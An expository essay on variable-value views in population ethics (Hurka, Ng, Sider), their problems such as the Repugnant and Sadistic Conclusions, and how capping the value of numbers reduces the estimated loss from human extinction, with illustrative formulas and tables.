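# Variable-value views of population and the stakes of human extinction

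## What are variable-value views, and why were they proposed?

Variable-value views are theories in population axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes that differ in how many people ever live and how well they live. On these views, an extra good life adds less value the more lives there are. The total value that numbers alone can add is limited, so past a certain point another billion happy people make almost no difference. The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed a view of this kind in 1983, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave one an exact formula in 1989, and the philosopher Theodore Sider built a variant in 1991 that ranks lives from best to worst.

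All three were responding to problems with two simpler theories, one that judges an outcome by people's total welfare and one that judges it by their average welfare. The views also bear on a well-known argument about human extinction. According to that argument, so many people might live in the future that even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction outweighs almost anything else one could do. This conclusion depends on counting every one of those future lives in full.

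### Counting the lives that extinction would prevent

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. It holds roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, each second's delay in settling the region means more than 10^13 fewer lives. If future people could also be simulated minds running on star-powered computers, the figure rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

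Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling the region sooner. An existential risk is one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to drastically and permanently curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades, so never settling the region is a far greater loss than settling it late. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gave totals instead of rates: at least 10^32 lives of a century each if future people are biological, and 10^52 if most of them are simulated.

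Suppose N people would live if humanity survived, with an average lifetime welfare of w. The welfare lost to extinction is then N × w, and an action that lowers the probability of extinction by p is worth p × N × w. If N is 10^32 and p is one in ten billion, the action is worth the equivalent of 10^22 lives, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive.

In this product, the last life counts exactly as much as the first, however large N grows. Bostrom acknowledges that his argument depends on this. It holds for any evaluation that does not discount the future and "does not count one person's welfare for less" because many other people are happy too. Variable-value views reject the second condition. Bostrom allows that part of the good might be something like diversity, which extra people supply at a falling rate. His conclusion would survive as long as some other significant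 part still added up in full, but a pure variable-value view has no such part.

### The total view and the average view

Bostrom's multiplication follows the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. A life at welfare zero is neither worth living nor worth ending. On this view, to use an example from the introductory survey *Population Ethics*, a hundred people at welfare 10 are exactly as good as two hundred at welfare 5.

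The problem appears when the numbers are more extreme. A billion people with excellent lives at +100 have a total welfare of 100 billion. Any population of more than 100 billion people at +1 has a greater total, although each life is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set the terms of the debate, named the general result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, points out that deriving this conclusion requires the usually unstated assumption that there is no largest possible population. Denying that assumption would be hard to justify.

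Not everyone finds the conclusion repugnant. *Population Ethics* gives reasons to distrust the intuition that it is: people have a poor grasp of very large numbers, and they tend to picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, when by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. These points weaken the intuition but don't obviously defeat it, since someone can keep both in mind and still prefer the billion excellent lives.

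The Repugnant Conclusion bears on extinction because it and the astronomical-waste argument both rely on the total view's multiplication by population size. A large enough population makes up for very low welfare in Parfit's case and for a very low probability in Bostrom's. Anyone who relies on the multiplication in Bostrom's case but abandons it in Parfit's needs to explain the difference.

The obvious alternative is the average view, on which the value of an outcome is lifetime welfare per person. Extra people at +1 then cannot compensate for the loss of lives at +100, because the number of people doesn't matter in itself. But ignoring numbers is also the view's flaw, as shown by a case of Parfit's to which Sider (1991) adds figures in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, each with a lifetime welfare of +100. They can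 create a hundred more people, each at +99, without affecting their own welfare. Doing so would lower the average from 100 to about 99.02, so the average view implies that the world would get worse, even though the new people would have superb lives and nobody would lose anything.

The average view has even stranger implications for extinction. If the 10^32 future lives would be exactly as good on average as the lives already lived, then on the average view preventing all of them would not make things worse, because the average would stay the same.

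So the total view seems to go wrong when populations are large, and the average view when they are small. Sider calls a theory a "compromise" if it stays close to the total view for small populations and close to the average view for large ones.

### Hurka's two principles

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, began from the judgement, which many people seem to share, that population growth is worth more when there are few people than when there are many, leaving aside any effect on those already alive. He drew an analogy with endangered species. People will go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because so few remain, and perhaps the same reasoning applies to human beings. Grill (2015), in *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv*, a Swedish article on the value of humanity's survival, adds that Hurka traced the concern for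 preserving species to Aquinas, Leibniz and Kant.

The analogy is suggestive, but someone who spends a fortune on the last forty members of a species is probably trying to keep the species in existence, not acting on the view that each animal's welfare counts for more than it would in a herd of thousands. Arrhenius has a related complaint about Hurka's further suggestion that, at very low numbers, an extra person should count for more than that person's own welfare. He suspects that this confuses the value a life has in itself with its usefulness in keeping a population going.

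Hurka presented the theory as a graph with population size on the horizontal axis, value on the vertical axis, and a separate curve for each level of average welfare. Every curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. To find an outcome's value, one picks the curve for its average welfare and reads off the height at its population size.

In the simpler principle, V1, the ceilings are evenly spaced. Doubling average welfare always doubles the value, but doubling the population at the same average always less than doubles it. Grill reports that two consequences of this led Hurka to prefer a second principle, V2.

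- On V1 it is always better to double average welfare than to double the number of people. This is odd when only a handful of people are left and extinction threatens.
- On V1 it is exactly as good to double average welfare as to make humanity last twice as long. The equality arises because Hurka works out a value for each moment and adds the moments up, so that twice the time gives twice the value. Survival then seems to have no special importance.

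V2 avoids both because it also gives each further rise in average welfare less value the higher the average already is. Hurka drew curves and gave no equation, but a square root shows the effect. If value depended on the square root of average welfare, doubling the average would multiply value by about 1.4. Doubling a tiny population would multiply it by nearly 2, and doubling humanity's duration would multiply it by exactly 2. V2 therefore gives more weight to human survival than V1 does. Later writers have mostly dropped V2. Sider discusses only V1, and the standard formula in Greaves's survey *Population axiology* has the same shape as V1. It multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that always rises, but ever more slowly, and approaches a limit.

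### Ng's proof and Theory X′

Parfit hoped to find a theory that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without absurdities of its own, and called it Theory X. In *What should we do about future generations?*, Ng (1989) argued that no such theory exists, because two principles it ought to respect together imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

One is the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding people whose lives are worth living, while affecting nobody else, never makes an outcome worse. The other, Non-Antiegalitarianism, holds that if two populations are the same size, and one has both perfectly equal welfare and a higher total, then that one is better. Denying this would mean treating inequality as a good that can outweigh a loss of welfare.

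The derivation uses one intermediate outcome. For example, ten billion people at +100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion. Adding 2 trillion people at +0.5, without affecting anyone already there, produces an intermediate outcome with 2.01 trillion people and a total welfare of 2 trillion. By the Mere Addition Principle, this is not worse than the starting outcome. If the same 2.01 trillion people were all at +1 instead, total welfare would be slightly higher, at 2.01 trillion, and everyone would be equal. By Non-Antiegalitarianism, that outcome is better than the intermediate one. If any two of these outcomes can be ranked, and "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, then the outcome with 2.01 trillion people at +1 is better than the one with ten billion at +100. The same argument works for a larger starting population or a lower final welfare level if more people are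 added in the intermediate step.

The proof compares totals only between populations of the same size, where a higher total is also a higher average. It matters because it does not assume the total view, so rejecting that view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A critic must also reject either one of the two principles or the assumptions about ranking.

Ng's Theory X′ gives up Mere Addition. It multiplies average welfare by a dampened count of people:

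f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1) = (1 − k^n)/(1 − k), with k between 0 and 1.

The first life adds 1 to the count, the second adds k, the third k², and so on. The total, f(n), stays below 1/(1 − k) however many people there are. With k = 0.9, ten people count as about 6.5, and a population of any size counts as less than 10.

Ng maintained that Theory X′ violates the Mere Addition Principle only in its less compelling cases, as long as k is close to 1. Arrhenius replies that if k = 0.99, adding a billion people to a population of a billion makes things worse even when the newcomers are 75 per cent as well off as the rest. But k = 0.99 puts the limit at a hundred lives, which a population of a billion far exceeds. If the limit is 100 billion, the same addition is a clear improvement. Arrhenius's general proof is harder to answer. For every k, and for every positive level of welfare the existing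 people might have, there is some lower but still positive level at which doubling the population makes the outcome worse.

Ng came to find the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and kept the total principle for impartial comparisons concerning future generations. Arrhenius reports that Ng advised those who still reject the conclusion to drop the Mere Addition Principle, as Theory X′ does. Ng also allowed that we may choose to be partial where our own interests are affected, trading some of our concern for future people against self-interest. In *Welfarism and utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) likewise treats the choice between the average and total principles as a puzzle that disappears once we separate ideal morality from self-interest. Bostrom's argument compares possible futures impartially, so Ng's position does not undermine it as a claim about what is better, and anyone who cites Theory X′ against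 it goes further than Ng did.

### A working formula

To see what a limit does to actual numbers, it helps to have a function that is simpler to handle than Ng's. The one used from here on is an illustration, and neither Hurka nor Ng proposed it:

V = average welfare × g(N), where g(N) = KN/(N + K).

N is the number of people who ever live. K is the cap, the limit that g approaches, measured in lives at full weight, and it corresponds to 1/(1 − k) in Ng's version. When N is far below K, g(N) is almost equal to N and the formula behaves like the total view. When N is far above K, g(N) is almost equal to K, and only average welfare can make much difference. The formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because a population at +1 can never be worth more than K, however large it is, and a large population at +100 easily exceeds that. Adding Adam and Eve's hundred descendants counts as an improvement,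 since with any large K it raises the value of their world from about 200 to about 10,100.

This function also settles a disagreement about what Hurka's view implies. Grill writes that an added life with positive welfare always has positive value on Hurka's principles, because the coefficient that multiplies total welfare always lies between zero and one. Sider reports the opposite: Hurka grants that adding a person whose life is worth living but below average can make the world worse, and regards this as acceptable. Sider is right about the formula. Average welfare is total welfare S divided by N, so V can also be written

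V = S × K/(N + K).

The coefficient K/(N + K) lies between zero and one, as Grill requires, but it falls for everybody whenever N rises. A new life adds its own welfare to S but slightly reduces the weight of every other life. An addition therefore improves the outcome only if the newcomers' welfare is above N/(N + K) times the existing average, however many newcomers there are. Grill's statement holds for newcomers at the existing average but fails for those far enough below it.

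The table uses K = 100 billion only to keep the arithmetic easy. The third column gives the weight of one more life at the average level, compared with 1 on the total view. The last column gives the welfare that a new life must exceed to make things better when the existing average is +100.

| People who ever live (N) | g(N) | Weight of one more average life | Welfare a new life must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
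| 102 | 102 | 1.00 | almost 0 |
| 1 million | 999,990 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 10 billion | 9.1 billion | 0.83 | 9.1 |
| 100 billion | 50 billion | 0.25 | 50 |
| 1 trillion | 90.9 billion | 0.008 | 90.9 |
| 10^32 | just under 100 billion | 10^−42 | just under 100 |
| 10^52 | just under 100 billion | 10^−82 | just under 100 |

Between 10 billion and 1 trillion people, the view shifts from being close to the total view to being close to the average view. Beyond that, additional people add little value. At 10^32 people, g is within a ten-billionth of one life of its cap, so moving from Bostrom's estimate for biological lives to his estimate for simulated lives, which is 10^20 times larger, adds less than that amount.

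All of this depends on K, which the formula leaves open. If K were 10^32 instead of 100 billion, Bostrom's 10^32 biological lives would still count for half their full number.

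## Can any version survive the objections of Parfit and others?

Every version proposed so far implies something that most people would reject, though different versions do so in different cases. Many of the examples below use K = 10 in the working formula to keep the figures small enough to check by hand. A larger cap gives the same results at larger populations.

### Good lives that make the world worse

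A hundred people at welfare 10 have a value of 90.9 when K = 10. Adding one person at welfare 1, whose life is worth living and who affects nobody else, lowers the value to 90.2, because each of the other hundred lives then counts for slightly less and the newcomer's welfare is too low to make up for this. A newcomer would need welfare above 9.09 to improve this world.

Some people can accept this, as Hurka did. Arrhenius (2000) reports in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that Parfit privately doubted the Mere Addition Principle for extra lives barely worth living, and thought most people would easily believe that adding such lives makes an outcome worse. That may be right about a life at 0.1, but it does not justify the verdict on a life at 9.

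Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, considers additions that also benefit everyone already there. Suppose the original hundred people rise from 10 to 10.1 while a hundred new people come into existence at 1, with reason to be glad they exist. Under the formula, this world's value is 52.9, far below the original 90.9. Yet Huemer defends the principle that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. Anyone who holds a variable-value view like Hurka's or Ng's has to reject that principle, which is harder to reject than Mere Addition.

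A different objection is that these views make the value of a new life depend on irrelevant facts. Parfit (1984) raised it against the average view in *Reasons and Persons*. If a child improves the world only by being better off than the average person in all of history, then prospective parents need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. But Parfit argues that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children."

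Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, used this argument against all compromise theories, claiming that they inherit the average view's faults once the population is large. In Sider's presentation, someone creates a hermit who will have a good life and never interact with anyone. Suppose there are a hundred modern people at welfare level 10 and a hundred ancient Egyptians, with K = 10 again. If the Egyptians also lived at 10, the hermit's welfare must exceed 9.5 to improve the world. If they lived at −5, it need only exceed 2.4. Creating a hermit at 5 is therefore a mistake in the first case and a good deed in the second, even though the hermit's life is the same.

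Parfit notes that the remote future would matter in the same way as the remote past. This is awkward for anyone who expects a vast future. With K = 100 billion and 10^32 future people with welfare of +100, a child born today at +60 makes the history of the world worse. A defender can reply that the loss is negligible, about 4 × 10^−20 units of welfare, but this is true only of small additions. If another 10^33 people at +60 joined the 10^32 at +100, average welfare would drop to 63.6 and the value of the future would fall by more than a third, even though nobody would be worse off and all the newcomers would have good lives.

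Another of Parfit's cases comes closer to extinction. A disease sterilises nearly everyone, and French scientists can make just enough antidote for France. The surviving French are slightly worse off than they would have been without the disease, but better off than people in other nations would have been. Suppose 10^13 French people live at +90 after the epidemic. Without it, there would have been 10^15 people, with the French at +91 and everyone else at +60. With K = 100 billion, and leaving past generations aside, the future with only the French is worth about 8.9 trillion and the other about 6.0 trillion. The formula therefore ranks the future with the epidemic higher, as the average view does.

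### Sider's ranking of lives

Hudson thought that every compromise theory would fail the hermit test. Sider answered with a counterexample called geometrism. It puts all the good lives in order from best to worst and divides the welfare of the i-th life by r^(i−1), where r is a fixed number slightly greater than 1. It ranks the bad lives separately, starting with the worst, and treats them in the same way. The value of an outcome is the sum of the two lists:

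G = (u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …) + (v₁ + v₂/r + v₃/r² + …)

Here u₁ is the welfare of the best good life and v₁ the (negative) welfare of the worst bad one.

When everyone has the same positive welfare u, the first list is a geometric series, and its sum stays below u/(1 − 1/r) however many people there are. With r = 1.01 and u = 10, the limit is 1,010, the value of 101 lives at full weight. This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population at +1 can never be worth more than 101, while a hundred people at +10 are worth about 637.

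Unlike the working formula, geometrism always counts the mere addition of a good life as an improvement. In Sider's proof, a newcomer takes a place in the ranked list of good lives, and everyone below moves down one. Each place then has an occupant at least as well off as its previous one, and there is one extra place at the end, so the sum must rise. For example, with r = 2, two people at 10 and 4 have a value of 10 + 2 = 12. If a third person arrives at 6, the value becomes 10 + 3 + 1 = 14. The person at 4 now contributes 1 instead of 2, but the newcomer contributes 3. So creating one happy hermit makes the world better, whatever the Egyptians' lives were like.

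Sider nevertheless declined to endorse the view, and conceded two problems. One is that it favours inequality, because it gives more weight to the better-off. With r = 2, welfare levels of 12 and 2 give 12 + 1 = 13, while welfare levels of 10 and 5 give 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, although the second pair has the larger total.

A value of r closer to 1 shrinks this effect between neighbours in the ranking, but not between people far apart in it. Arrhenius describes the general pattern, and r = 1.01 gives an example. More than a billion people all start at 10. One of them then rises to 10.1 and a billion others fall to 1, leaving at least 999 people at 10. Geometrism counts this as an improvement, because all the places below the thousandth together weigh only about 0.005. The view therefore violates Ng's principle of Non-Antiegalitarianism, which Huemer thinks almost nobody would give up.

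The bias would matter greatly in a long future. For a cap of 100 billion lives, r must exceed 1 by about one part in 100 billion. If 10^32 people then had equally good lives, the top trillion places in the ranking would account for more than 99.99 per cent of the value. Everyone else's lives could become barely worth living with almost no loss of value.

The other problem that Sider concedes is a variant of the hermit case. Suppose someone will create two hermits, with r = 2, and can give them welfares of either 10 and 5 or 11 and 2. If nobody else ever lives, the first pair is better, by 12.5 to 12. Now suppose there was also a single ancient Egyptian at 8, who ranks between the two hermits in welfare. The second pair is now better, by 15.5 to 15.25. The Egyptian's welfare is irrelevant to whether one should create a happy hermit, but it can still affect how one should divide welfare between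 two of them. Sider's counterexample defeats Hudson's general claim, but it is not a theory anyone would want to hold.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

In the earlier example of a hundred people at 10, with K = 10, adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than no life at all, lowers the value from 90.9 to 90.0. Adding a hundred people at +1, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 52.4. If those are the only choices, the formula ranks adding the person at −1 as better.

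Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion: when adding people without affecting anyone else, it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. He showed that Ng's Theory X′ implies it and that no choice of k avoids it in large populations. There, the conclusion follows even if the added good lives are only slightly worse than the existing ones. If K = 100 billion and 10^32 people already live at +100, adding as many again at +99 lowers the average to 99.5. Adding 10^29 people at −100 lowers it only to about 99.8, so the formula ranks adding the miserable lives as better.

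The name makes this sound worse than it is. On the formula, both additions are bad, and someone can prefer the lesser loss without being pleased about it. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, calls the name unfair when discussing views on which a life worth living makes things worse if it falls below some higher threshold. He also says he cannot see how such a view could be true.

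The Sadistic Conclusion is also closely tied to the failure of mere addition. If adding a large group of good lives can make an outcome much worse, adding one slightly bad life can easily do less harm. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, cite a proof by Franz and Spears that avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion and accepting mere addition are equivalent under some further conditions, including continuity and the Pareto principle. Treating the two as wholly independent objections would therefore be double counting.

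Nor is the problem peculiar to variable-value views. Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations by welfare must imply the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or an anti-egalitarian conclusion, if it meets three conditions:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still.
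- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.** For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.

The anti-egalitarian conclusion is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower but still positive average welfare. The total view accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, Theory X′ accepts the Sadistic Conclusion, and geometrism accepts the anti-egalitarian conclusion. Arrhenius considers avoiding such conclusions by holding that some populations can't be ranked against each other, but he doubts that a theory concerned only with welfare could explain why.

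A theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson applies to a smaller class of theories but makes fewer assumptions. As Bossert and colleagues report it, no theory that compares populations of equal size by their total welfare can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions, given a mild regularity condition. (The condition is weaker than assuming that, for every population, adding one person at some welfare level would make things neither better nor worse.) The working formula belongs to this class, because at any fixed population size a higher total gives a higher value.

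Bossert and colleagues extend the result to a wider family that includes Hurka's principles. They assume a "limit property" instead of comparison by totals. As more people at one level of welfare are added to any group, the whole population must eventually rank between one in which everyone is slightly above that level and one in which everyone is slightly below it. The original group's inequalities therefore eventually stop mattering. Geometrism lacks this property because its best-off lives keep their full weight however many others there are. This weighting lets it avoid both conclusions but also makes it favour inequality.

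Critics of variable-value views can fairly point out that the total view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. But it does so by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, so their objection is most persuasive to people who never found that conclusion very troubling.

### Lives not worth living

The most damaging objection, if the future population is large, concerns people whose suffering makes their lives worse than nothing. In chapter 18 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks whether a theory that limits the value of good lives should also limit the badness of bad ones.

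One version that fails limits the value of good lives but not the badness of suffering. If it counted all suffering in full, an enormous population of wonderful lives could be worse than the present one simply because each life contained some intense pain. Parfit avoids this by counting in full only the suffering in lives not worth living, since in a good life other things make up for the pain. He then imagines a population in which nearly everyone is far better off than people are today, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life worse than nothing. The share of such lives is much smaller than in the actual world. As this population grows, the value of the good lives approaches its limit while the badness of the wretched ones keeps growing, so at some size the population as a whole becomes bad.

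The working formula gives that size if K = 100 billion, good lives are worth +100, and each wretched life counts in full at −100. The good lives can then never be worth more than 10^13 in total. If one person in ten billion is wretched, the wretched lives cancel that value when the population reaches about 10^21. At Bostrom's 10^32, there would be 10^22 wretched people, and the bad would outweigh the good a hundred billion times over. The theory therefore makes extinction far better than a vast future, rather than a small loss, unless wretched lives were rarer than one in 10^21.

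Another option is to apply the limit only to people alive at the same time, but Parfit shows that this leads to what he calls the Absurd Conclusion. On this view, a century with ten billion people, one of them wretched, is good, and a longer history can add such centuries without limit. Suppose instead that 10^22 people live in a single century, one in ten billion of them wretched. With the same figures as before, the century's value is about −9 × 10^13. If the same lives were spread over a trillion centuries, with ten billion people in each, the total value would be about +9 × 10^23, so a change in timing alone would turn a terrible outcome into a superb one. Parfit considers whether inequality within a generation might be worse than inequality between generations, but this doesn't help, because in both cases each wretched person is far worse off than ten billion contemporaries.

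This has a peculiar implication for space settlement. If each of the Virgo Supercluster's 10^13 stars supported ten billion people, 10^23 people would be alive at once, 10^13 of them wretched. In every century, their suffering would outweigh the capped value of everyone else's lives a hundred times over, whereas a civilisation that stayed on one planet, with the same proportion of wretched lives, would be good.

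If a view counts everyone who ever lives as one population, it no longer treats space and time differently. But Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, find a similar absurdity in this version. If we keep adding exact copies of a good population that includes a few bad lives, the total eventually becomes bad, though no copy is worse than the original. It might then be good that there is life on Earth but bad if many other planets had life just like it.

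The remaining option is to limit the badness of suffering too, as Theory X′, the working formula and geometrism all do. Parfit calls this "much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion", because the agony of one more person is just as bad however many others are in agony. With K = 100 billion, a world with 10^15 people in agony would be only about 10 per cent worse than one with 10^12, though it has a thousand times as many victims. In his 2016 paper, Parfit makes the same point against views on which the value of good lives diminishes, arguing that they cannot plausibly treat bad lives either in the same way or differently.

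Arrhenius also shows that when a population is miserable overall, Theory X′ can count adding a miserable person as an improvement, if that person is less miserable than the rest. In the working formula with K = 10, a hundred people at −10 have a value of −90.9, and adding someone at −5 raises it to −90.5. Geometrism avoids this problem but has another, which Arrhenius credits to Krister Bykvist. If everyone is in torment, Geometrism counts adding another tormented life together with one barely worth living as an improvement. The added tormented life comes last in a long list of bad lives and counts for almost nothing, while the life barely worth living is the only good one and counts in full.

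In a mostly happy future, the formula would give almost no weight to suffering. If 10^22 of Bostrom's 10^32 people were at −100 and the rest at +100, the average would fall by only 0.00000002, and value would fall by about 2,000 units, as much as twenty excellent lives add in a small world. Geometrism has the opposite problem. Its lists of good and bad lives would both be far past the cap, so they would cancel almost exactly, even with ten billion happy people for each wretched one.

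Parfit concluded that we should abandon the limit on the value of good lives. Someone who wants to keep a limit can instead raise it until the unwelcome conclusions apply only to populations that will never exist. On the theory that counts bad lives in full, if one life in ten billion is wretched, the future becomes bad overall once its population reaches about ten billion times K. With K = 10^32, a future of 10^32 people would be safely good. But a limit that high would remove only half the value that the total view assigns to those lives.

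## How much of the loss from extinction does the cap remove?

Suppose the cap is 10 billion lives and future people would be as well off on average as past ones. Losing 10^32 future lives is then about as bad as forgoing benefits worth 10 billion average lives. On the total view, the loss would be worth 10^32 average lives, so the cap removes practically all of it. But this result depends on applying the cap once, to all of human history, and on leaving animals and any life elsewhere out of the count. Dropping either assumption can bring back much of the loss.

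### One cap for all of history

The arithmetic that follows is an illustration built on the working formula, not a published estimate. It uses timeless counting, which applies g once to everyone who ever lives. Suppose N people have lived so far, including those alive now, with an average welfare of 1. If humanity survives, F more people will live, with an average welfare of q. The two possible histories have these values:

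Extinction now: NK/(N + K)

Survival: (N + qF)K/(N + F + K)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

KF[qK + (q − 1)N] / [(N + K)(N + F + K)].

This number means little until we compare it with something. If humanity is about to end, giving existing people extra welfare equal to one average life adds K/(N + K) to the value of history. Dividing the difference by that amount gives the value of the forgone future in average lives:

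R = F[qK + (q − 1)N] / (N + F + K).

R excludes the harm extinction would do to the people it killed. On the total view, the corresponding figure is qF. The table uses N = 10^11, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, and F = 10^32.

| Future average welfare (q) | R if K = 10^10 | R if K = 10^11 | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 1 | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^32 |
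| 0.9 | −10^9 | 8 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^31 |

For a future this large, R is almost exactly qK + (q − 1)N, which does not depend on F. Survival reaches half of its maximum value when F equals N + K. With K = 10^10, that is 110 billion people, or eleven centuries at 10 billion people a century.

The quality of future lives matters much more. With K = 10^10, doubling future welfare multiplies the loss by twelve, compared with two on the total view. If q is below about 0.91, the loss is negative, so the formula ranks extinction above a vast future of good lives that fall slightly short of the past average. A higher cap lowers this threshold, which is 0.5 at K = 10^11.

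R is also the largest benefit that existing people should forgo to secure the future. At q = 1 and K = 10^10, it is 1.25 average lives for each of the 8 billion people now alive. With their lifetime welfare now at 1, the formula would favour extinction over survival if extinction somehow came with a rise above 2.25 for everyone.

The result is very different if existing people must lose welfare for humanity to survive. In the history where humanity survives, each person's welfare has a weight of only K/(N + F + K), so the largest acceptable loss is F[qK + (q − 1)N]/(N + K), or about 9 × 10^30 average lives at q = 1. By this formula, it would be right to make everyone alive today wretched if that were the only way to guarantee the future. The working paper *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) found the same pattern on the average view. The loss worth imposing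 grows in proportion to the future population, because the misery of a few billion people hardly changes an average taken over so many. A cap therefore limits the benefits that people should give up for survival, but does little to limit the losses they should accept.

All these figures assume a fairly low cap. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, give a reason to set it much higher. They start from a very weak version of mere addition, which is that adding a life that is excellent by the present standards of rich countries, such as a typical professor's, should not make any realistic history of the world worse. They also assume that the future will be long and prosperous, with average welfare over all of history higher than the average up to 2020.

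In the working formula, suppose that 10^32 people will live and will be on average 10 per cent better off than the professor. Adding the professor then makes things worse unless K is at least 10^31. With a cap that high, 10^32 future lives at the average level still count as about 9 × 10^30, but the formula also ranks 200 billion people at +1 above a billion at +100. Spears and Stefánsson prove more generally that, given their assumption about the future, variable-value views that satisfy their weak principle imply countless particular cases of the Repugnant Conclusion, though not the fully general version. (They exclude Sider's view, which accepts mere addition without restriction.) A defender can keep the cap low by denying the principle, but must then accept that adding another professor's life would make a sufficiently good history worse.

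### A separate cap for each moment

Hurka's own version instead values each moment separately and adds up the results. K then limits how many people alive at once can matter, but there is no limit on how much value humanity can accumulate by lasting longer.

Suppose 10 billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives for a century. That makes 10^17 lives. If K is 10 billion people at a time, each century counts as 5 billion lives and the whole period counts as 5 × 10^16, so the cap removes only half the loss. With timeless counting and the same K, this future would be worth only 10^10 average lives, at q = 1.

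If 10^32 people lived over the same billion years instead, with 10^25 alive at a time, each century would count as almost 10 billion lives. That is only twice the value of staying on Earth with a population of 10 billion. Settling other star systems would matter mainly because it could make humanity last longer. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) cites a projection that multicellular life on Earth will end in 0.8 to 1.2 billion years, and notes that space settlement could let the descendants of Earth's life survive far beyond that.

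Summing over moments assumes that a life has a definite value at each moment and that these values add up to the value of the whole life. Grill, who shares Hurka's aim of giving value to humanity's survival, objects to both assumptions in *The Sum of Averages* (2023). Grill points out that it is hard to say when a relationship or an accomplishment makes a life better, and that even someone who cares only about pleasure may think its distribution over a life matters.

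The other objection is that summing over moments can make it good for people to die early. With K = 10, as in the earlier example, adding one person at level 1 to a hundred people at level 10 lowers the value. If those numbers describe welfare at a moment, that person's death raises the value at every later moment, even though the years lost would have been worth living. On the total view, a person's death raises the value only when their remaining life would be bad. According to Grill, Hurka was aware of the problem but seemed to see no way around it.

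Grill's 2023 article avoids both difficulties for a related view. It assigns each life to the year it begins, averages the lifetime welfare of everyone born that year, and adds up the yearly averages. Extending a good life then raises the average for its year of birth. One could do the same for a variable-value view by applying g to each year's births.

Any such view has a further problem, however. If centuries add up without limit, a population at +1 that lasts more than a hundred times as long as an equally large population at +100 is better. Hurka raised this version of the Repugnant Conclusion against summed averages in 1982. Grill is not troubled by it and regards it as a consequence of valuing humanity's survival. It should trouble anyone who adopted a cap to avoid the original conclusion, because per-moment counting blocks that conclusion for populations living at the same time but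 allows a version of it for populations spread over time.

In the best-known comparison in this debate, at the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to say the opposite. Timeless counting is awkward here because killing people lowers the welfare of their lives but does not reduce the number who have ever lived. Under per-moment counting, the deaths directly reduce the population being counted.

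In a population of 8 billion equally well-off people, if K is 10 million, the first 99 per cent of deaths remove 11 per cent of the value at that moment, and the last 1 per cent remove the other 89 per cent. The 80 million survivors of the first war are eight times the cap, so most of the value remains. This gives Parfit's ranking without appeal to future generations. If K is 1 billion, the first 99 per cent of deaths remove 92 per cent of the value and the last 1 per cent remove 8 per cent, which is the more common ranking.

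These shares cover a single moment, but Parfit's main concern was the long future that the second war would prevent. If the survivors of the first war restored the population within three hundred years, that war would destroy less than three hundred years' worth of value. If humanity otherwise had a billion years ahead, the second war would destroy over three million times as much, under either cap.

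### Counting beings whom extinction would not affect

The formula for R counted only humans. But if animals have welfare, they are part of the population too, and so are any beings elsewhere in the universe. On a variable-value view, their existence can make an enormous difference to the value of saving humanity, moving it back towards the total view's figure, which their existence doesn't affect.

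Let N include the whole background population, meaning all beings whose existence and welfare are the same whether or not humanity survives. When N is far larger than both F and K, R approaches (q − 1)F, where q now compares future humans with the background average. The cap then no longer limits R, which grows in proportion to the number of future people. With N = 10^36, F = 10^32 and K = 10^10, a future twice as good as the background average is worth nearly 10^32 average lives, and a future at 0.9 of the background average is worth about −10^31. If q is exactly 1, the 10^32 future people are worth only a million average lives.

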